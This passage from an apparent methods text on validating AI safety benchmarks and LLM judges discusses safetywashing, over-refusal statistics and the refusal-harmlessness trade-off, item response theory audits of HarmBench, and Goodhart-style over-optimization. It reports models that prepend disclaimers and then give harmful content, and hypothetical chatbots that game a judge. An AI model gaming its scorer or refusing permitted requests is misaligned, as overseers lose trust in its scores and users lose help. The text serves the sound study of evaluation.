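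Respect is much more like privacy than fraud in this regard. Whether budgeting advice is disrespectful can depend on whether the tenant asked for it, which a scorer can't infer from the word "respect" alone. If two developers each wrote a respect judge from the tenants' original sentence, the judges could easily rank the same chatbots differently. The written definition should reduce this problem. To check, the developer can give it to two people who have never met, have each build a judge from it, and compare the rankings.

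Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so "privacy" may cover different prompts in different benchmarks, and they describe the category analysis as exploratory. They did not separate the effects of the judge model from those of its instructions or threshold. Three of the five scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so they are less independent than Campbell and Fiske would have wanted. The matrix had no human ratings, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the benchmarks measure what people mean by harm.

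### Safety scores and general capability

Politeness is the obvious alternative explanation for a high respect score. For safety benchmarks, the alternative that has attracted most attention is general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are better at everything. The title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

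The researchers first gave 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about 71%. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this score, reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

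| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would rate highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
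| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, but it was hard to tell which ones from their names. More capable models did better on ETHICS because it tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and they know more. They did worse on the sycophancy test, which measures what a model tends to do.

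Sometimes a different formula was enough to separate the intended value from another one. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy because part of its formula rewards being right. A measure without that part had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and later results differ in some respects. The main follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. Benchmarks labelled as ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, which broadly supports the earlier result. Safety benchmarks with the same label also often correlated weakly, so two "bias" scores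 might not measure the same thing even if capability had no influence on them.

BBQ, the bias test used on the 2023 Public model, produces both an accuracy score and a bias score. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

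*Safetywashing* found that scores on BBQ questions that include the information needed for an answer correlated at 0.77 with capability, while scores on questions that leave it out correlated at −0.37. Huang and colleagues used the second type and reported bias rather than accuracy, so this criticism doesn't invalidate their result. It applies to the many companies that report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

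### The format of the test as a rival explanation

Desai and colleagues also looked for effects of method. In one regression, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted their similarity far better than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. But the regression could hardly separate the effect of format from that of concept, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks in the comparison used an LLM judge, while the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks used automatic matching. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, is better evidence of a method effect, since its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests.

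*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives cleaner evidence because it put the same questions to models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Measured safety was higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 percentage points for BBQ and 19.6 points for sycophancy. The scoring also changed, from matching an answer to using an LLM judge, so the gaps can't be attributed to format or scoring alone. Someone comparing two published scores hardly needs to know which change caused the gaps.

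The tenants' developer could make the same mistake by comparing last year's score from a tick-box survey with this year's score from an LLM judge. The chatbot may not have changed even if this year's score is higher.

### Can a harmlessness score be told apart from refusal?

A chatbot that refuses every request never helps anyone commit a crime, so it would get full marks on a test of only harmful requests. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model turns down harmless requests, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods to look out for.

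*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on both toxic and safe prompts. Models that rejected a larger share of the toxic prompts also tended to reject a larger share of the safe ones (rank correlation 0.89). Successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same trade-off. Its refusals of difficult but safe prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version rejected only 62% of toxic prompts. On this evidence, a harmlessness score largely measured how readily a model refused prompts in general.

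Two later studies found no such trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models. A trade-off would have produced a strong negative correlation, but the correlation was −0.03. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of safe prompts and giving unsafe replies to 0.2% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, with rates of 40.7% and 11.7%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation of −0.10 across 72 models.

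Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Cui and colleagues correlated two rates of refusal, so a model that generally tends to refuse would score high on both. They also built their hardest safe prompts from ones that several leading models had refused. Hasan and Biswas counted a reply to a toxic prompt as safe if it did no harm, whether or not the model refused. This measure is closer to what most people mean by harmlessness, and it lets a model do well by answering carefully.

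But this can't be the whole explanation. Deniz and colleagues also counted harmless answers as safe, on newly generated prompts, and found a strong link between safety and over-refusal. For the 14 models in their main results, the rank correlation works out at about 0.79. Their panel consisted mostly of leading models, whereas the panel with the −0.03 correlation included weak models that failed at both tasks, which can hide a trade-off among the better ones. Similarly, the robotics study found signs of a trade-off within model families but none overall.

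Harmlessness and refusal are therefore separable, but a developer can't assume that a particular score separates them, so it is better to report how a model achieved its score. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, divides non-harmful results into refusals and safe answers. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals, which matters to someone who needs an image.

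Averaging different safety tests can hide the distinction. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard that combined seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses many requests produces little text for the language tests to judge. The combined ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on new harmful prompts (−0.02), while an average of the seven refusal tests correlated at 0.67. They report the same problem in a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, but there the combined average did slightly better than the refusal tests alone (0.60 against 0.51). That comparison covered only ten models, too few to confirm or refute the general claim.

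### When the judge rewards the sound of a refusal

A scorer may also respond to the wording of a refusal rather than to what the reply does. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, took replies to safety-related prompts and made a copy of each that was identical, including any harmful content, except for an apology added at the start. They asked 11 judge models which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie, but most judges favored the version with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. One judge, Command R, favored the version without it.

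The effect was smaller when judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies raised its win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with the five most affected judges. These judges are older, and newer ones may do better. The more lasting finding is that judges in closer agreement with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to apologies. If most safe replies in a test happen to contain an apology, a judge can match people's verdicts just by checking for an apology.

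Models do produce replies that exploit this weakness. Deniz and colleagues found that the largest Gemma-3 model handled fewer harmful prompts safely than the smallest (85.5% against 93.8%), partly because it would add an ethical disclaimer and then provide the harmful content in full. Simple keyword matching is especially likely to misscore such replies. Gringras rescored replies by looking for typical refusal phrases and found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

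The same experiment would work well for the tenants without any new ratings. The developer could take 50 replies that members had marked as disrespectful, add "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" to the start of each, and score them again. Members might think slightly better of a reply with a friendly opening, so a small rise would be tolerable. But if a lecture about budgeting went from 3 to 6, the judge would be scoring the opening rather than whether the reply was respectful.

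In the tenants' case, the equivalent of refusal is a chatbot that answers every question with "please consult a solicitor". It never lectures anyone or doubts anyone's word, so a judge that checks only for disrespect would give it the highest score. This is a good reason to keep the requirement that a reply answer the question asked.

### When two good qualities really do go together

Two scores can correlate strongly even when both measure what they should. A more capable chatbot, for example, is better at working out what a tenant is asking and so less likely to give her unwanted advice, which might raise its respect score along with its mathematics score. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can capture a real safety property and still track capability, in which case the property will probably improve as models do. A weak correlation doesn't always indicate a faulty measure either.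 Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may depend on the task, the user and the setting, so two sound tests of it needn't agree.

A valid respect score can therefore correlate with politeness, and the members' own ratings show how closely. After correction for unreliability, their respect and politeness ratings correlate at 0.45 / √(0.68 × 0.75) = 0.63. Different members gave the two ratings, so this correlation can't come from individuals who liked a reply and rated it highly on both. With the same correction, the judge's two scores correlate at 0.74 / √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.90. A correlation of 0.63 plausibly reflects the replies themselves, and the excess in the judge's scores comes from its failure to distinguish the two qualities.

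The judge is not completely insensitive to respect, however. A partial correlation estimates how closely the judge's respect scores follow the tenants' respect ratings among replies that the tenants consider equally polite:

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.62 \times 0.45}{\sqrt{(1-0.62^2)(1-0.45^2)}} \approx 0.39$$

A result of zero would have meant that the judge was responding only to politeness. The result was 0.39, so it may be worth improving the judge's instructions rather than starting again.

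The most direct test uses replies that have only one of the two qualities. The developer could write 40 warm replies that lecture the member and 40 blunt ones that give her exactly what she asked for, then have members confirm which they find more respectful. Such replies may be rare in ordinary use, so a judge's scores can conflate the two qualities for months without anyone noticing. If the judge scores the blunt replies higher, its high correlation with politeness elsewhere does little harm.

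*Safetywashing* recommends that researchers design safety benchmarks whose scores don't correlate with capability. This makes sense for directing research towards problems that better models won't solve on their own, but it is poor advice for measuring a community-defined value. The tenants want their questions answered, and more capable chatbots are better at that, so a respect score that excluded everything capability improves would leave out part of what they asked for. The correlation matters more when the developer claims credit for a gain. If a new chatbot scores higher after training on the tenants' definition, the fair comparison is with an equally capable chatbot that never had that training.

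## Testing whether one number fits one value and every group

A judge whose scores match the tenants' respect ratings better than their politeness ratings can still produce a misleading average. Respect may consist of several qualities that don't rise and fall together, so two chatbots with the same score could fail members in different ways. Members may also react to the same reply in opposite ways, so an average could match the association's overall view but not the view of any group in it.

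### Item response theory

To find out whether a set of questions measures a single attribute, psychologists use item response theory, which predicts each answer from a property of the person and properties of the question. AI researchers treat models as the people and test prompts as the questions, or items. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model *m* passes item *j* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

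Here θ is the model's level of the attribute, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level. A model whose level is 1 above an item's difficulty passes it 88% of the time if *a* is 2, but 62% of the time if *a* is 0.5. Rasch models are a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination.

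The formula assumes that each model has only one θ, and researchers can test this assumption. If one attribute explains all the answers, then once we know a model's θ, learning that it passed one copyright question shouldn't help us predict whether it passes another. If it does help, the copyright questions have something in common that θ leaves out. Researchers can then give each model several θs and see whether these predict unseen answers better.

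### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this test to HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Four of its datasets seem to measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. On three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so those scores barely distinguished the models.

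The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items consist of 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests that come with a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and scored how well each one predicted the hidden responses using log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome, so a lower score means better predictions.

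| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| The overall pass rate as the prediction for every response (own calculation) | about 0.63 |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions, one for each harm topic | 0.255 |

The three-dimensional model predicted outcomes better than the one-dimensional model in all five random splits of the data. The one-dimensional model typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of 72%, and the three-dimensional model 77%. A single dimension, together with the differences between items, therefore predicts quite a lot but misses some systematic variation.

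Copyright is the clearest example. A model's level on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with its level on contextual ones, but only at 0.451 with its level on copyright. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on whether it memorised them, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The case for reporting copyright separately is therefore much stronger than the case for separating direct from contextual requests.

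The fit of the one-dimensional, two-parameter model looks faulty. Its log-loss was 0.470, against 0.330 for the one-dimensional Rasch model, and it also fitted the training data worse. That shouldn't happen, because the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model. The main result doesn't depend on this fit, since the three-dimensional Rasch model also had a lower log-loss than the one-dimensional Rasch model (0.263 against 0.330).

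### Equally able models from different developers

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if groups with the same level of the attribute have different chances of passing it. Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal ability, then compared the odds that each developer's models passed each item within each band. This procedure, the Mantel–Haenszel test, flagged 13 items, and a second method flagged 17.

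Almost all of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items. The first method then flagged one item and the second flagged two. This is probably because two models can reach the same overall score in different ways. If one refuses more direct requests and the other reproduces less copyrighted text, items of either kind will seem to favour one developer.

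The audit doesn't prove this. The separate scores come from the same items the researchers were testing, so they could absorb a real difference between the developers. Models from one company also share training methods, so 11 of them provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would. If the overall ability estimates came from the faulty fit, some of the original flags may be artifacts.

Groups can differ in average score without DIF. Closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench items and open-weight models passed only 50.7%. The open-weight models were less likely to refuse overall, and once the researchers allowed for that, neither method flagged any item.

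Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, give a more general reason for caution. Psychologists developed these tools for tests that many people take, whereas AI benchmarks have far more items and test few models, which often cluster by ability. These differences can greatly affect estimates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their set of models in half and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical constraints that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

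### What other safety scores combine

In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *BenchMIRT*, which fits a multidimensional model to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

BBQ, the social bias test, was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. One of its questions concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A wrong answer can come from the stereotype that old people can't use apps, or from a failure to track who did what. This result, which comes from individual questions rather than whole benchmarks, agrees with the correlations between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks in earlier work.

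WildJailbreak mixes harmful jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts that test for over-refusal. Success on the harmful prompts was related to safety, while success on the harmless ones was related to reasoning. A developer who sees the average score across both rise can't tell whether the model has become safer or just better at recognising harmless prompts.

BenchMIRT also found that HarmBench's copyright questions had much less to do with safety than its other questions did, which supports the audit. But BenchMIRT found two main dimensions across 16 benchmarks. The audit found that HarmBench alone needs more than one, though it did not establish how many. The number of dimensions probably depends on which items and models researchers include, so the dimensions are not a list of the attributes that exist.

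The names researchers give to dimensions also need checking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm are the only two they scored by matching strings of text, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The evidence for refusal strictness is better, because models that did better on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

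### Respect as a checklist

The tenants' definition has three parts, which amount to answering the question, believing the member and not lecturing. Suppose chatbot A always answers and believes the member but lectures in 60% of its replies, while chatbot B always answers and never lectures but doubts the member's word in 60%. Both pass 80% of the checks, but a member whose landlord has called her a liar would find them very different.

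The developer doesn't have dozens of chatbots to apply item response theory to. A simpler check is whether replies that fail one part of the definition also tend to fail the others. If they don't, the total is a checklist score rather than a measure of one attribute.

A checklist can still be useful. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. But the community's members would have to decide how much each part counts, and the developer should report the score for each part alongside the total.

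### When groups read the same reply differently

A score has measurement invariance if it means the same thing for different groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of statistical methods, defines this for a single item: people with the same standing on the attribute should give the same distribution of responses, whatever group they belong to. A simple model of a tenant's answer to one question about a reply is

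$$x = \nu_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is her answer, η is how respectful she finds the reply overall, *g* is her group and ε is random error. If λ differs between groups, answers depend more strongly on perceived respect in one group than in the other. If ν differs, one group gives higher answers about replies that both groups find equally respectful. Comparing the groups' averages is safe only if both λ and ν are the same.

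In the invented case, suppose that 15 older and 15 younger members rate the same four replies for respect.

| Reply (invented) | Older members | Younger members | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline, uses no name | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lectures about budgeting, uses no name | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the deadline, begins "Hi Margaret" | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gives the deadline, begins "Dear Mrs Shah" | 6 | 4 | 4 |
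| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Older members find being addressed by first name overfamiliar, while younger members find being addressed by surname cold. The judge's ratings agree with the younger members' on every reply, but its average matches both groups' averages, so a developer who compared only averages would miss the older members' disagreement. If the developer then made the chatbot use first names throughout, the judge's score would rise while older members became less satisfied.

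The two replies without names are anchors, items that work the same way for both groups. Their ratings show that neither group is simply stricter. Both groups need to rate some of the same replies because, if each rated only the replies its own members received, a lower average among older members could mean that they were harsher raters or that the chatbot treated them worse. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap between two groups of 15 on one reply has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.1, which is small enough to detect the two-point gaps in the table but not a half-point gap.

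Most tests of invariance also need several questions about the same thing, but the tenants' judge gives a single rating. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for single ratings, but advises against it when a scale with several items is available. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, built a scale of this kind for hate speech, with statements such as "This post shows a lack of respect for others." The tenants could do the same by rating each part of their definition separately.

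### Disabled people's judgments of ableist comments

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States rated social media comments aimed at disabled people. Of the 200 comments, 175 were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). Four language models and three toxicity classifiers scored the same comments. The table shows average toxicity for the ableist comments, on a scale of 1 to 10, and how closely each AI system's ranking matched the disabled raters' ranking.

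| Rater | Average toxicity | Rank correlation with disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 0.475 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 0.455 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 0.362 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 0.509 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 3.34 | 0.361 |

Gemini gave comments the lowest average score of the four language models but ranked them best, so a model can be too lenient overall and still be the best at telling worse comments from milder ones. Perspective's scores are probabilities that readers will find a comment toxic, not ratings of how toxic it is, so its low average is weaker evidence against it than its low correlation.

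The largest gaps were on comments that sound friendly. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Three of the four language models did not differ significantly from non-disabled raters. A developer who validated a judge against the general public could therefore approve one that misses what disabled people object to. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but finding out would require the same test.

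Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared disabled people in two countries, 130 in the United States and 45 in India. On the ableist comments, their average ableism ratings were fairly close, at 6.47 and 6.97 on a scale of 0 to 10. Individual comments could be far apart:

| Comment | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
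| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

American participants found the compliment condescending, while Indian participants took it as encouragement. The Americans thought the question about a partner was rude but could apply to anyone, while the Indians thought it played on disabled people's fear of being a burden. Only three to five people rated each comment, and these are among the most striking of 100 examples, so the gaps are probably exaggerated. The correlation between the two groups' ratings, 0.554, is a fairer summary.

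The study also includes a close parallel to the tenants' disagreement about first names. Hindi has casual and formal words for "you", and the researchers translated every comment both ways. Indian participants tended to read the casual version as coming from a friend, and rated it slightly less toxic. Llama, Claude and the Indian model Krutrim rated the casual version as more toxic. The evidence about the participants is weak, because the reported test statistic (*Z* = −1.86) falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Gemini, like the participants, rated the casual version as less toxic, so not all models make this mistake. It is also unclear whether people would take casual address from a chatbot as a sign of friendship.

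### How large group differences usually are

Such examples can make groups look more different than they are. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour. White raters were somewhat more sensitive to openly hostile words, and raters of colour to context-dependent material. But this difference explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for what all raters had in common.

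Differences within groups can be much larger than differences between them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages probably refer to odds rather than ratings. Yet chance-corrected agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, so a rater's gender or politics does little to predict how they will rate a particular reply.

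Judges have group-related biases of their own. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with a hate speech scale that researchers had built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person. A developer could not correct all the differences by subtracting a constant, because 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group still showed a significant difference after the analysis allowed for each model's overall strictness. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims especially readily, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

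Combining AI judges from several companies may not correct their errors. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and 247 people in the UK rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. On average, the models' ratings were only 0.11 points lower than the people's on a five-point scale, but the gap varied sharply with the attribute in the stereotype. American, European and Chinese models had much the same pattern of errors, so averaging their ratings would leave most of that pattern in place.

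### Choices when invariance fails

In an ability test, an item with DIF may be unfair, and test makers often remove it. *Differential Item Functioning* stresses that a DIF flag is only a reason to inspect an item's content and purpose. For a community-defined value, the difference between groups may be part of what people meant. If older tenants find first names disrespectful, dropping forms of address from the score would remove something they asked for.

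Rewriting the item can sometimes get both groups to read it the same way. The chatbot could ask members how they want to be addressed, and the judge could then check whether it complied. This takes little work, but it works only when people can state their preference in advance. Telling the judge who the raters are is less promising. When Phutane and Vashistha added India to the instructions, most models' scores hardly changed. The one clear exception, Nanda, rated ableist comments less severely.

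If no rewording works, the developer can report a separate score for each group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a 2022 study of rater identity, set a precedent by comparing specialised pools of raters with a general one, and Phutane and colleagues note that ratings from such pools improved the resulting models. Separate scores show which groups are badly served, but each score is based on fewer raters, and someone has to record which group each member belongs to. Scoring by group also treats everyone in a group alike, which is hard to justify given the low agreement within Ali's groups. The developer still has to decide which chatbot to use when the groups prefer different ones.

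Weighting each group's ratings can produce one overall score per chatbot, but statistics can't determine which weights to use. Suppose chatbot A always uses first names and chatbot B always uses surnames. Older members rate A 4 and B 6, while younger members rate A 6 and B 4. With equal weights, the chatbots tie at 5.0. If older members ask 70% of the questions and the developer weights by use, B wins by 5.4 to 4.6. If younger members receive most of the eviction notices and the association weights by what is at stake, A could win. Pooling all the ratings also weights them, in favour of whichever group supplies more. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) cautions that a crowd's collective judgment of severity may not match that of historically marginalised groups.

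The last option is to compare groups only on anchors, or not at all. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchors to put models' safety scores in different languages on a common scale. But good anchors are hard to find, and a second statistical method still flagged the average anchor in three of nine languages. For the tenants, using anchors would mean comparing older and younger members only on replies that use no name. That comparison would be fair, but it would leave out forms of address. Making no comparison is statistically safer, but the association would then have no score that could show if the chatbot treated older members worse.

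## What happens when a model is trained on the score

All the tests so far use replies that a chatbot wrote before it was trained on the score. If the developer in the invented case rewards the tenants' chatbot for high scores, the chatbot will produce more of whatever the judge rates highly, including kinds of reply that were too rare to appear in any test sample. The judge's scores could therefore match members' judgments well in March and poorly in June, even if its instructions stayed the same. Researchers use the term over-optimization for training or selecting on a score past the point where the value it stands in for stops improving.

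### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that patterns in past data tend to break down once someone uses them "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the more familiar wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

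Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The last column applies them to the tenants' judge.

| Variant | Why the score fails | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score matches the value imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly luck | The judge gives a 7 to some replies that members would rate 5, and picking the top scorers collects these errors |
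| Extremal | The score follows the value among ordinary cases but not among extreme ones | One "thank you" goes with respect. The trained chatbot thanks a member in every paragraph, and she feels mocked |
| Causal | The score responds to something that accompanies the value without producing it | Replies that quote a member's own words usually deal with her problem. The trained chatbot adds the quotation and still answers a different question |
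| Adversarial | Someone, or the model itself, games the score | The chatbot ends each reply with a note that it meets the association's definition, and the judge gives it credit for this |

Regressional error is the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, points out that a developer who knows how noisy the score is can expect less from a high one. This correction doesn't work for the other three kinds of error, because the test sample contains little or no information about them.

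### Picking the best of 16 replies

The simplest way to optimize for a score is best-of-*n* selection. The developer generates *n* replies to a question, has the judge score them, and sends the member the highest-scoring one. The model doesn't change, so the effect is fairly easy to calculate.

In the invented case, the judge's respect scores correlate at 0.55 with the tenants' ratings, or 0.67 with respect itself after correction for noise in those ratings. The correction does not adjust for noise in the judge's scores, because replies are selected on those scores, noise included. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the highest-scoring of 16 replies will score 1.77 standard deviations above average, and its actual respect will be 0.67 × 1.77 = 1.18 standard deviations above average. A third of the apparent gain is error, but the members are still much better off, and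 choosing from more replies would help them further.

Now suppose the judge overrates one reply in 100, perhaps because the reply adds warm apologies to a lecture. The judge scores these replies above all ordinary ones, but members rate them 2 standard deviations less respectful than average.

| Replies to choose from | Gain in score, normal errors | Gain in respect, normal errors | Chance that at least one reply fools the judge | Change in respect if such replies exist |
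|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 4% | +0.58 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 15% | +0.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.56 | 47% | −0.13 |

With 64 replies to choose from, bad replies cancel the whole gain, even though the judge's scores are higher than ever. Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. If only one reply in 1,000 fooled the judge, a random test sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none. But picking the reply the judge scored highest out of 1,000 would leave members about half a standard deviation worse off than with no selection.

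The 0.67 may also overstate the agreement to expect in best-of-*n* selection. It came from replies to different questions, and some of the agreement may come from differences between the questions, since replies about arrears tend to go worse than replies about repairs. Best-of-*n* selection compares replies to the same question, which may be harder for the judge to tell apart.

### When large errors are not rare enough

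Theoretical work on Goodhart's law has focused on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. They almost never occur in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, and are uncommon but far more frequent in a heavy-tailed one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. Suppose the two are independent. If the error's tail is light enough, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising *V* for as long as *V* can rise. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of *V*, then

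$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge t] = E[V]$$

Replies with extremely high scores are then no better, on average, than replies picked at random, because an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error.

During training, developers commonly penalize KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an extremely high average score with almost no divergence by very rarely producing a reply with an extremely high score, even if its replies are no better than before.

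Scores from the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, although both models are small and old. They also doubt that error and value are independent in practice. The tenants' 1-to-7 scale protects them from this extreme case because it rules out gigantic scores. It gives less protection against the lecture wrapped in apologies, which only has to reach the top of the scale.

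El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with a thick enough tail, the correlation between score and value can turn negative among the top scorers. For such cases they suggest a limit on how selective to be. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

may do harm. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. For the tenants' 0.67, the formula gives more than 100%, so no selection would be safe. But with normal errors, the same 0.67 made the best of 16 replies a clear improvement. The correlation doesn't tell the developer which of these situations applies. Having members read the highest-scoring replies is more informative, since that is where large errors in the chatbot's favour would collect.

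### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true value rises and then falls. Collecting enough ratings from people would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the public. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies using this model's "gold" scores and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs. They then selected replies with the smaller models and checked those replies against the gold scores.

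They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* selection,

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

so the best of 16 has a *d* of about 1.35. The gain in the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α determines how quickly the true value improves at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization counteracts this. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when *d* = α/(2β). Past *d* = α/β, the replies are worse than with no selection.

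With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 16 gives a gain of 0.90, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 0.66. On a curve like this, a developer who stops somewhat early loses little of the gain.
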